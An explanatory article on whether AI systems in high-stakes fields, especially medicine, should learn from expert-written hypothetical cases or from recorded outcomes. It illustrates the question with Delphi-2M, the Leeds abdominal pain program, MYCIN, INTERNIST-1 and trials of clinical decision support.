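# Training AI on Expert-Written Hypothetical Cases or on Real Outcomes in High-Stakes Fields

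## Hypothetical cases, real cases, expert answers and observed outcomes

An artificial intelligence (AI) system learns its task from examples called training data. In fields where a wrong decision can kill someone, developers have two main ways to get these examples. They can ask specialists to write hypothetical cases and the answers they judge right, or they can collect records of real people and what happened to them. Medical researchers have worked with both kinds of data since at least the early 1970s. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar choice when they train a model to handle dangerous requests.

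A hospital group might want software to recommend treatment for a serious infection. In a few weeks, a few specialists could write several hundred hypothetical patient cases, with a recommended drug for each. The cases would expose nobody's medical history and could include complications that a doctor sees once in a career, but the recommendations would reflect any mistaken beliefs the specialists share. Real patient records would take longer to obtain but would show who lived and who died. Records can also mislead. For example, if doctors gave one drug mostly to the sickest patients, it could look less effective than it is.

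### Two separate questions

A training case can describe a real patient or an invented one, and its answer can come from a specialist or from a record of what happened. A developer can make these two choices separately, so there are four combinations. People often describe this as a choice between synthetic data and real data, which treats the two choices as one.

| | Expert answer | Observed outcome |
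|---|---|---|
| **Hypothetical case** | Watson for Oncology: invented cancer patients, with the treatments doctors recommended | Delphi-2M, second version: invented life histories, with illnesses and deaths generated from a model of real records |
| **Real case** | A bone-age tool: children's hand x-rays, with radiologists' estimates of skeletal age | Delphi-2M, original version: real people's health records, with the diseases and deaths that followed |

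*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study of five tools, including the bone-age tool, at a large American hospital. The bone-age tool's developers took the average reading of three pediatric radiologists as the correct answer. A breast-imaging tool at the same hospital also learned from real images, but its answers came from biopsies performed within 120 days of the mammogram. A biopsy can show that a radiologist misread an image, which another radiologist's opinion cannot do.

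Delphi-2M is an example for both cells on the right. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, using the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. They then used the model to generate invented life histories and trained a second version on those alone. On real people, the second version had an average AUC of 0.74, three percentage points below the original. AUC is roughly the chance that a model ranks a person who goes on to develop a disease above one who does not; guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The invented people have no observed outcomes. Their outcomes were generated by a model trained on recorded ones, so mistakes in the first model can pass into the second.

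Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the training data of general-purpose medical models released since 2023. They concluded that the main difference is whether the answers come from experts or from observed outcomes, rather than whether the cases are real or hypothetical. Several of the largest models were trained on real patients' notes and scans, but only some smaller models, built purely from electronic health records, were trained on treatments paired with what happened next. Their position paper argues for more use of outcomes, and its argument concerns treatment. They accept that people are the proper judges of qualities such as empathy.

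### Learning from answers and learning from scores

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then adapt it to a task, usually by one or both of two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a case with a target answer. The model assigns the target a probability, and the training program computes a penalty from it, usually the negative logarithm. If the model gives the target a 20% chance, the penalty is about 1.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next example. What the model learns depends on the kind of target. If specialists chose treatment A in every case, the penalty is lowest when the model assigns A a probability of 100%. If the target is whether each patient survived, and 75 out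 of 100 similar patients did, the penalty is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance of survival. The training procedure is the same for both kinds of target, and it doesn't check whether either is accurate.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a doctor, from a second model applying a rubric (a list of written criteria), or from a measured result. The model can discover answers that nobody wrote down for it, but it improves only by whatever standard sets the score. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note that OpenAI researchers relied on 40 contractors when they used human preferences to train a version of GPT-3. The OpenAI researchers warned that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

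Developers call the standard in either method the "ground truth". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* defines it as what developers consider the "correct" answer to the problem the tool is learning to solve. In supervised fine-tuning, that is the target answer, and in reinforcement learning, it is whatever determines the score. The term came into use in remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement taken on the ground to check an image taken from above. It has a looser meaning in machine learning. Högberg and colleagues list four current sources of ground truth: direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus, and synthetic data.

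A widely used dataset from 1981 sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compiler took the labels from a field guide and, as a sensible precaution, classed every mushroom of unknown edibility as poisonous. The dataset does not record which mushrooms those were, so nobody can now separate them from the ones known to be poisonous. A model that matches every label has therefore learned to classify some mushrooms as poisonous only because their edibility was unknown.

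The managers whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had the same difficulty with living experts. All five tools had high reported accuracy but disappointed when the hospital tried them. The managers first examined the tools, then began to doubt the expert readings they were using to judge them, and one said they didn't know whether the radiologist was right.

### Three sources of error

No system could avoid every error, because some patients die unpredictably. A trained system's avoidable errors have three sources. It may have learned from too few examples, from cases unlike those it is used on, or from wrong answers.

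Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put this into a theorem about systems that sort cases into two classes. A system's error in use can be no larger than the sum of its error on the kind of case it trained on, the difference between the two populations of cases, and the difference between the two sets of correct answers. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, give a version that shows where the number of examples enters. With high probability,

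error in use ≤ best achievable error + 2C√(V/n) + 2 × (answer gap) + 2 × (case gap)

Here n is the number of training examples, V measures how flexible the family of possible models is, and C is a constant. The answer gap is the share of training cases whose training answer differs from the true one. The case gap is the largest difference between any group of cases' probability in training and its probability in use. If 10% of patients in the written cases have kidney disease and 40% of real patients do, the case gap is at least 0.3.

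Adding more examples of the same kind shrinks only the term with n in it, not the two gaps, and halving that term takes four times as many examples. The formula gives an upper bound, often a loose one, so it is more useful for sorting errors than for predicting their size.

A case gap can also exist between two sets of real people. When Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M, unchanged, to Danish records instead of British ones, its average AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The drop can be much larger. Högberg and colleagues cite work on MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made a public dataset artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. The remedy is to add cases from the place where the model will be used, or to write hypothetical cases that resemble those more closely.

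Adding more questions does not correct wrong answers if they are all checked against the same incomplete source. Kaul and Khurshid describe a 28-year-old woman who had been in hospital nine times in a year with inflammation of the pancreas. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the inflammation resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned her published case into a multiple-choice question and had Google's Gemini model check it against the drug's official label. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they attached the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, but checking a thousand more questions against the same label would leave the same gap, because the label does not cover unapproved uses.

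The case gap is also easier for a developer to notice than the answer gap. To estimate the case gap, Ben-David and colleagues suggest mixing the two sets of cases and training a classifier to tell them apart. If it does little better than chance, the sets are close. This method needs no answers, so a hospital could compare hypothetical cases with real charts before anyone knew how the real patients fared. Estimating the answer gap requires real cases with trustworthy answers, which a developer working from hypothetical cases tends to lack. Ben-David and colleagues expected the answer gap to be small in practice and focused on the case gap. That assumption is reasonable for their example of spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but much bolder for the question of which of two treatments saves more lives.

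Adding a little real data to a hypothetical set may not help. If a developer pools 200 real cases with 9,800 hypothetical ones and counts them all equally, the hypothetical ones carry 98% of the weight. Feng and Tian describe a rule under which a developer pools the two sets when the estimated gaps between them are small compared with the uncertainty in the real data, and otherwise trains on the real data alone.

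### A made-up example: two treatments

In a made-up example, 70% of patients with some disease survive on treatment A and 75% on treatment B, but experts believe A is better. Even careful experts could believe this, because a doctor who gives A to 20 patients sees about 14 survive and never learns that B would probably have saved one more. Kaul and Khurshid say this missing comparison limits what clinicians can learn about treatment from their own practice.

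One developer asks the experts to write cases and mark the better treatment, and they mark A every time. A model trained on 100 such cases learns to recommend A, and training on 100,000 makes it recommend A more firmly. In the formula, the answer gap is 1, its maximum. When doctors follow the model, five more patients per hundred die than would have died on B.

A second developer has records from a trial that randomly assigned 100 patients to each treatment. On average, 70 survive on A and 75 on B, but chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 6 percentage points, more than the true difference of 5. In about one such trial in five, A appears better. With 500 patients per treatment, this happens in about 4% of trials, and with 2,000, in about one in 5,000. Random assignment matters because if doctors had chosen who got B and given it mainly to the sickest patients,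 A could appear better even in a million records. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication.

Records are the better guide in this example because the experts are wrong. If the experts had believed in B, the hypothetical cases would have taught the right answer immediately, while the small trial, with 100 patients per treatment, would still have missed it one time in five. Experts who are right more than four times in five on questions like this are therefore a better guide than a trial of that size, though hardly any could match one with 2,000 patients per treatment.

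### Why developers use hypothetical cases

Medical developers most readily cite privacy as their reason for using synthetic data. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) used synthetic patient charts to teach a model to assign the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) presents thirteen systems for channels or languages in which labeled real messages were unavailable. One of them sorts postpartum women's messages by urgency. Shmatko and colleagues checked that their synthetic life histories were no more similar to the training records than the histories of people outside the training set were.

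Kaul and Khurshid answer that medical models already learn from sensitive patient data, and that outcomes are no more sensitive than the rest of it. They concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for large-scale training. In any case, privacy is a reason to use invented patients, but it does not settle where the answers should come from, as the second version of Delphi-2M shows.

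Developers also create cases because real examples can be scarce or missing, as Feng and Tian note for self-driving cars and rare medical conditions. A developer who creates a case can also know its exact answer. For example, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test whether radiologists and software find them.

Standards also change. When a new drug arrives, existing records describe care without it, and the outcomes of care with it take time to appear. A breast-imaging manager told Lebovitz and colleagues that it takes at least a year to find out whether a clear reading missed a cancer. Experts can write new cases within days, but their written guidance also goes out of date. Kaul and Khurshid complain that committees update clinical guidelines very infrequently.

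Finally, some disasters cannot be allowed to happen just to observe the outcome. A developer cannot let a model help someone release a pathogen in order to record what follows, so it has to imagine the situation and decide in advance what the model should do. Much alignment fine-tuning, the further training meant to make a model behave according to its developer's stated values, uses invented situations like this. If the developer chooses the wrong answer, there is no outcome data to reveal the mistake.

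## The Leeds abdominal pain program: clinicians' estimates against patient records

Doctors can check their diagnosis of sudden abdominal pain unusually quickly, because a surgeon who operates can often see what was wrong. In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues used this to compare experts' beliefs with patient records. Their computer program used a patient's symptoms and examination findings to calculate the probability of each of seven conditions, including appendicitis, perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain (pain with no apparent cause).

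The program needed a table of how common each condition was and how often patients with that condition had each symptom. Patient records could supply these numbers, but few hospitals had suitable records. Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969), in *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, blamed this shortage for how little computer diagnosis had affected medical practice, and proposed using physicians' estimates. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, recalls that several researchers at the time favored estimates because they would make large patient surveys unnecessary.

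A table of estimates can serve the same purpose as a set of hypothetical cases. If clinicians estimate that 90% of people with appendicitis have a certain symptom, the program gives the same results as one built from 100 invented appendicitis patients, 90 of them with the symptom.

### Bayes' rule

The Leeds program used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. So did 60% of the diagnostic systems in a review of 58 studies by Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*. The rule is

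P(disease | symptoms) = P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease) / P(symptoms)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(disease) is the prior, the chance of the disease before anyone looks at the symptoms.

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis and the other 70% have non-specific pain. Suppose also that its records show a certain symptom in 60% of the appendicitis patients and 30% of the others. Out of 100 patients, 18 would have appendicitis and the symptom (100 × 0.3 × 0.6), and 21 would have non-specific pain and the symptom (100 × 0.7 × 0.3). A patient with the symptom would therefore have an 18 in 39 chance of appendicitis, or 46%.

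Now suppose experts estimate the two symptom rates at 90% and 10%. Textbooks describe typical cases, so a doctor can easily overestimate how cleanly a symptom separates two diseases. The same calculation then gives 27 in 34, or 79%, and the program's leading diagnosis changes from non-specific pain to appendicitis.

| | Recorded rates | Experts' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis patients with the symptom | 60% | 90% |
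| Non-specific pain patients with the symptom | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of appendicitis if the symptom is present | 46% | 79% |
| Chance of appendicitis if the symptom is absent | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters more for safety. One in five patients without the symptom has appendicitis, but the risk based on the experts' numbers is less than one in twenty.

Such errors multiply when a patient has several symptoms. For two symptoms with these rates, the recorded numbers give a 63% chance of appendicitis and the experts' numbers give 97%. Both figures assume that the symptoms are independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, having one symptom makes the other no more or less likely. If the two symptoms always occur together, the second adds no information, so the right answer is still 46%. Gammerman and Thatcher note in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence*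 that most computer diagnosis relied on this assumption, and they analyzed abdominal pain records without it. A program with accurate records can still make this mistake because the assumption is built into its formula.

### One program, two sources of numbers

In a comparison published in 1972, Leaper, Horrocks, Staniland and de Dombal ran the program in two modes on the same 472 patients with acute abdominal pain. Both modes used the same formula, but one used data from 600 real patients and the other used six clinicians' estimates of probabilities, such as how often a given symptom occurs in a given disease.

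Rogers and colleagues report that the program diagnosed 91.1% of patients correctly when it used patient records and 82.2% when it used clinicians' estimates. Among 472 patients, that is 42 wrong diagnoses with the records and twice as many, 84, with the estimates.

In the Leeds group's 1971 trial of 304 patients, the most senior doctor to see each patient was right 79.6% of the time, and the program, using records, was right 91.8% of the time. If anything, the comparison put the program at a disadvantage, because it worked from the notes a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) made on first seeing the patient, while the senior doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. The group also counted eight patients as failures for the program because their conditions were not on its list.

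The two groups of patients were not identical, so the 79.6% and the 82.2% are only roughly comparable. Even so, the program was about as accurate as the clinicians when it used their estimates. It clearly beat them only when it used figures from patient records that they did not know.

Two other early comparisons disagreed with each other. Rogers and colleagues report that in 1974 Birk's group found 84% accuracy with records and less than 70% with physicians' estimates. In 1971, Gustafson's group found that estimates performed as well as records and took less time and money to collect. The review treats the Leeds and Birk results as strong support for records. That seems fair for those two programs, but three studies are probably too few to settle the general question.

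The choice of formula usually made less difference than the choice between clinicians' estimates and patient records. Studies that ran two formulas on the same data found gaps of 1% and 4%, but one comparison of ten formulas found a spread of 13%, larger than the gap between the two Leeds modes.

### Why the estimates were worse

Errors in clinicians' estimates can vary from one clinician to another, or clinicians can share the same error. Dolan, Bordley and Mushlin (1986), in *An Evaluation of Clinicians' Subjective Prior Probability Estimates*, asked 104 clinicians to estimate probabilities from written summaries of real patients. Even for the summary they agreed on most, their estimates ranged from 2% to 82%. Averaging the estimates would remove much of that variation.

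Averaging clinicians' estimates does not remove an error that most of them share. A survey described in the limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios* gave practitioners hypothetical cases, including one about a woman's risk of breast cancer. Their median estimate of her risk before any test was 5%, while the evidence supported 0.2–0.3%. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate was 50%, compared with a true figure of 3–9%.

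Bayes' rule shows that nearly all of the practitioners' error after a positive mammogram came from their starting estimate. Their median estimate rose from 5% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 19. The correct rise, from about 0.25% to between 3% and 9%, multiplies them by roughly 12 to 40, so the practitioners gave the positive result about the right weight. After a negative result, their median stayed at 5%, as if the result were uninformative, when the risk should have fallen below 0.05%.

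The Leeds records were also unusually good. According to Hasman, the group tested whether different clinicians recorded the same finding in the same way, dropped the items that clinicians interpreted too differently, and wrote exact definitions for the rest. Most developers of the period used whatever was in old hospital files, which Rogers and colleagues describe as often incomplete and hard to interpret. The 1972 result is therefore evidence for using records that researchers have collected carefully, and much weaker evidence for using a hospital's ordinary files.

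### Artificial case histories

The Leeds group also used a computer to produce artificial case histories, each with an intended diagnosis. Medical secretaries and technicians agreed with the intended diagnoses, as did most of the clinicians. If people with no medical degree can find the intended answer, the cases probably contain a recognizable pattern and little else. Real patients were harder to diagnose, and in the 1971 trial the admission diagnosis matched the final one in only 44.8% of cases.

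The group suggested that clinicians weigh the consequences of a diagnosis as well as its likelihood, so a clinician who departs from the intended answer may be guarding against a dangerous possibility. Suppose missing a case of appendicitis does five times as much harm as an unnecessary operation. Operating then does less expected harm than not operating if the chance of appendicitis is above one in six, or about 17%. In the made-up hospital, a patient without the symptom has a 20% chance of appendicitis and should have the operation, even though appendicitis is not the most likely diagnosis. A clinician using the experts' numbers would calculate a 5% chance and send the patient home.

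Most diagnostic programs of the time did not account for this and treated every wrong diagnosis as equally serious. Any accuracy figure, including the two from 1972, also counts all errors equally. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* similarly concludes that whether a statistical rule or a doctor's judgment is better for a condition depends on the benefits of correct positive diagnoses and the harms of false ones.

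Deliberate caution may explain some of the senior doctors' errors in the 1971 trial, but not all of them. The doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, while the program did so in six. But the doctors also missed 10 of the 85 real cases of appendicitis, and six of those 10 patients waited more than eight hours for surgery. The program missed one case. A doctor who over-diagnoses appendicitis to be safe should miss fewer cases than the program, not more.

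### The program in other hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, followed 16,737 patients at eight hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. By then the program compared each new patient with data on 6,000 people from 13 countries. The study compared 4,075 patients seen before the computers arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards.

The accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.34).

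A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a new tool from the effects of other changes made at the same time. In this study, doctors also had to fill in a structured form for each patient. In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave some doctors the form without the computer, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors with both reached 64.8%, so more than half of the improvement came with the form alone. Doctors also became more willing to commit to an initial diagnosis. The share of patients without one, which the study counted as an error, fell from 14% to 2%.

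The program's own leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which researchers could check it, compared with 91.8% in Leeds in 1971. Adams and colleagues point out that more junior doctors were now examining the patients, and that doctors often skipped the computer when the diagnosis seemed obvious. With the skipped cases included, the program's accuracy was just over 70%.

Hasman gives two further reasons why the program was hard to move to other hospitals. Hospitals have different priors because their mix of patients depends on whom local doctors refer. If half the patients at another made-up hospital have appendicitis instead of 30%, a patient with the symptom has a 67% chance of it, but a program that still uses the old prior will calculate 46%. Doctors in different places also used the same terms to mean different things, which Hasman thought could make the program dangerous.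 The remedy, training clinicians at each new site, took a lot of work.

Few hospitals kept the program in regular use. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that introduced it in 1987. After a year, only two still used it routinely. Hasman attributes much of this to the time clinicians needed, which was five minutes per patient with the desktop version.

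*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006) pooled 32 accuracy studies of this and similar tools. The tools' false-alarm rate was about 62% of the rate for unaided doctors. They may have missed more disease, but the evidence was uncertain. The review concluded that such tools could help confirm appendicitis but not rule it out.

It also found that tools performed far better at the hospital that developed them than at independent ones. The diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in people with the disease and in people without it, was 8.2 times higher at the home hospital. That is roughly the difference between a tool that correctly classifies 90% of each group and one that correctly classifies 76%. Tools also scored better when their own developers ran the evaluation. Both findings should lower confidence in the 91.1% from 1972,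 since the Leeds group tested its own program in Leeds. They affect the comparison between the two modes less, because the same group tested both modes on the same patients.

Only one study of effects on patients was eligible for the review, a randomized trial of 5,193 patients. Doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8% of patients to hospital, and doctors with one admitted 34.2% to 38.5%. The trial found no evidence of a difference in burst appendixes or unnecessary operations, the outcomes that had improved greatly in 1986. The review estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. Randomized trials of later decision aids have also produced mixed results.

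### When experts' numbers work

Programs based on expert knowledge sometimes work better on new groups of patients than programs based on statistics. Rogers and colleagues describe two studies of psychiatric diagnosis in which decision trees were more accurate on a new population than formulas fitted to patients from the original one. The trees follow a sequence of questions written by specialists. The specialists had not drawn their rules from any single group of patients, so the rules were less likely to fail when the group changed.

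The best-known success for probabilities taken from an expert is Pathfinder, a program developed in the 1980s by David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz, Bharat Nathwani and colleagues. It helped pathologists identify more than 60 lymph node diseases from features seen under a microscope. Nathwani, a specialist in these diseases, supplied the probabilities. An early version treated the features as independent, and a later one included the connections between them. In an evaluation published in 1992, the later version was at least as accurate as the specialist.

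This differs from the Leeds experiment in several ways. Many of the diseases are rare, so records would have given poor estimates. With 168 appendicitis patients, a recorded symptom rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 14 patients, it is about 26 points, and an expert can easily do better than that. Nathwani had also spent a career seeing these features alongside the diagnosis, whereas a doctor in an emergency department often never learns what happened to a patient. And the correct diagnosis of a lymph node is largely a specialist's reading of the tissue. The answer gap in the previous section's error formula was therefore probably small from the start.

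Psychologists have found that a formula can also outperform an expert when it is fitted only to the expert's judgments. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas fitted to outcomes, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg tested formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments instead. He used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had classified 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test scores. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict that clinician's judgments. He then compared the clinicians' judgments and the formulas' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, the clinicians averaged 0.28 and the formulas 0.31. Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in a university's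 admissions decisions, where a model of the committee's judgments predicted students' later success better than the committee had.

The model outperforms the clinician because it is consistent. A tired or distracted clinician may judge the same scores differently on different days, and the fitted formula averages out those lapses. The formula keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence, including any errors in it. If every clinician gives too much weight to one score, so will every model of them. The size of the gain in Goldberg's data fits this account, since consistency added 0.03, while a formula fitted directly to the patients' diagnoses scored 0.46.

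A program built from experts' judgments should therefore beat the experts if their main fault is inconsistency, but at best match them if they share a false belief. Patient records can correct a shared false belief if there are enough of them, they describe findings in a standard way, and they cover patients like those the program will be used for. The Leeds group's records met all three conditions for the more common causes of abdominal pain. A developer with records of only 14 patients, or with records from a hospital that uses terms differently, may do better to ask a specialist.

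## From MYCIN to breast screening: tests on chosen cases and trials on patients

Surgery often showed whether the Leeds program's diagnosis was right, but there is no such direct check on a choice of treatment. Some researchers who built programs to recommend treatment in the 1970s therefore asked specialists whether they approved of the advice. Others compared programs' diagnoses with confirmed ones, and later researchers ran trials to find out whether doctors and patients did better with a program. Programs that did well on one kind of test often did not do well on the next.

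### MYCIN and its judges

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN to identify the organisms behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It contained several hundred if-then rules, which the team wrote with infectious disease specialists. A typical rule linked the site of an infection and the appearance of the bacteria under a microscope to the organism probably responsible. The specialists also gave a number for how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion.

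In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded test of MYCIN on ten real patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know the program's meningitis rules picked the cases from a county hospital's charts, and all ten had been difficult to diagnose. The set had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections, with no more than three viral ones, so it was more varied and difficult than the meningitis a hospital normally sees.

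MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Yu's team added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They did not know which prescriptions came from a computer, so distrust of computers could not lower MYCIN's ratings.

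The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and between 42.5% and 62.5% of each Stanford specialist's. Eight judges rated ten cases, so each prescriber received 80 ratings. MYCIN was rated acceptable 52 times and the best specialist 50 times, a difference that means very little. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism.

The judges' disagreement with the Stanford specialists is at least as important as MYCIN's score. They rejected more than a third of each specialist's prescriptions. If specialists had broadly agreed on how to treat these patients, the Stanford group should have scored far higher. MYCIN's 65% therefore measures the judges' approval rather than its accuracy. The judges may have rejected some good prescriptions and approved some bad ones. The patients' recoveries could not show whether MYCIN's prescriptions were good either, because the patients had often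 received a different treatment from the one it recommended.

MYCIN never entered routine care. It ran on a large shared research computer with no connection to hospital records, and a doctor had to spend half an hour or more typing answers to its questions. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed someone. The 1979 test did not address any of these problems, since no doctor had to use the program while treating a patient.

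### Hard cases with confirmed diagnoses

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested their program on published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. They counted a diagnosis as correct if pathologists had confirmed it or if everyone agreed that the patient had the condition, a firmer standard than approval.

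INTERNIST-1 covered more than 500 diseases. For each one, the team reviewed the medical literature, consulted experts and scored how often each finding occurs in the disease and how strongly the finding suggests it. A finding that occurs only in one disease added 80 points to that disease's total, and one that weakly suggested the disease added 4. The program subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease could not explain. It settled on a diagnosis once the leading disease was 90 points ahead of the next. Miller and colleagues describe the scores as judgments, because in most cases the literature contained no real measurements.

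The test cases included 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's own clinicians 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print 35. The program also proposed slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than either group of doctors, 11 against 13. Its developers still concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

The choice of cases makes the result look better than it would be in practice. The team started with 42 cases from 1969, a year not used during development, and dropped 23 because the program lacked at least one of their major diagnoses. Dropping them is fair in a test of how the program reasons, but a doctor with an undiagnosed patient cannot know in advance whether the program covers the disease. The team estimated that it covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If it got 58% of those right, as it did in the test, its success rate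 across all major diagnoses would be a little over 40%.

Like the Leeds formula, INTERNIST-1 wrongly counted related findings as separate evidence. For example, patients with raised levels of the pigment bilirubin in their blood usually have it in their urine too, but the program counted the two findings separately. This biased it toward whichever disease most commonly explained both.

By the 1990s companies were selling diagnostic programs to doctors. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. In an editorial in the same issue, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs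 a C.

Most of the diagnoses on the programs' ranked lists were irrelevant, and on average the lists left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and, on reflection, found relevant. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. A test on written summaries could not show whether busy doctors could do that.

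QMR did worse outside such a test. Two physicians who knew the program but were not experts in it separately entered chart details for 154 patients referred by other doctors with undiagnosed illnesses. One got the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases and the other in 36%, both well below the lowest figure in the 1994 comparison. The studies may have counted correct answers differently, but they also used different patients and had different people entering the data.

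### Trials with doctors and patients

A controlled trial compares care given with a program to care without it. In *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005) reviewed 100 such trials, 88 of them randomized. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of the results it measured showed a statistically significant improvement. They applied this rule separately to what clinicians did, such as ordering a recommended test, and to what happened to patients.

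| Type of system | Trials in which clinicians' performance improved | Trials in which patients did better |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Reminders for preventive care | 16 of 21 | 0 of 1 |
| Managing a disease | 23 of 37 | 5 of 27 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 19 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| All | 62 of 97 (64%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

Two later reviews found a similar gap. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings* (Heselmans, Van de Velde and colleagues, 2009) reviewed software that guides doctors through multi-step guidelines for outpatients. The software improved care in 7 of 17 studies and patients' health in none. It also did no better than a paper copy of the same guideline. Similarly, the paper form accounted for more than half of the benefit in the British abdominal pain study.

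In 2020 Janice Kwan and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 108 controlled trials of computerized decision support systems, with about 1.2 million patients. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as whether patients' blood pressure was under control, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

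According to Garg and colleagues, the systems' advice usually came from expert opinion or clinical guidelines. Many trials then measured clinicians' performance by how often they followed that same advice. Such a trial can show that the software changes what doctors do, but it would give the same result if the advice were wrong. Following a guideline is a proxy for better health, which means it is recorded in place of the result that matters. Garg's team thought bad advice was an unlikely explanation for the lack of benefit to patients, but they did not check the advice.

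Systems also improved clinicians' performance more often in trials run by their own developers (74%) than in other trials (28%). Developers may have provided better training and support, or they may have judged results more leniently and left failures unpublished. The review's data could not separate these explanations, but only better training and support would benefit a hospital buying the software, and only if the hospital paid for them.

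### Why better care may not show up in patients' health

In a made-up example, 300 of every 1,000 patients with some condition do not get a drug they should. A program identifies 80% of them, or 240, which would look impressive in a test on written cases. Doctors act on half of its alerts, so 120 more patients get the drug. If the drug prevents one death for every 50 people who take it, the program prevents two or three deaths per 1,000 patients.

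A trial with about 200 patients in each group would probably detect the improvement in care, from 70% of patients receiving the drug to 82%. If 5% of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need roughly 125,000 patients in each group to detect the fall in deaths as reliably. The median trial in Garg's review had 488 patients in total, and only nine of the trials reported choosing their size to detect a change in a patient outcome. Many trials were too small to detect a modest benefit, so the 13% in the table is weak evidence that the systems do nothing for patients.

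Losses can begin before the program gives any advice. In the sample case that Miller and colleagues printed for INTERNIST-1, the user had to enter 65 findings in the program's own vocabulary before it asked its first question. Automatic links to medical records remove the typing but depend on what doctors have recorded. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes software that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been removed, who are more prone to certain infections. The software looked for the operation in each patient's list of current problems. That list omitted the operation for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned it, so no reminder appeared for them.

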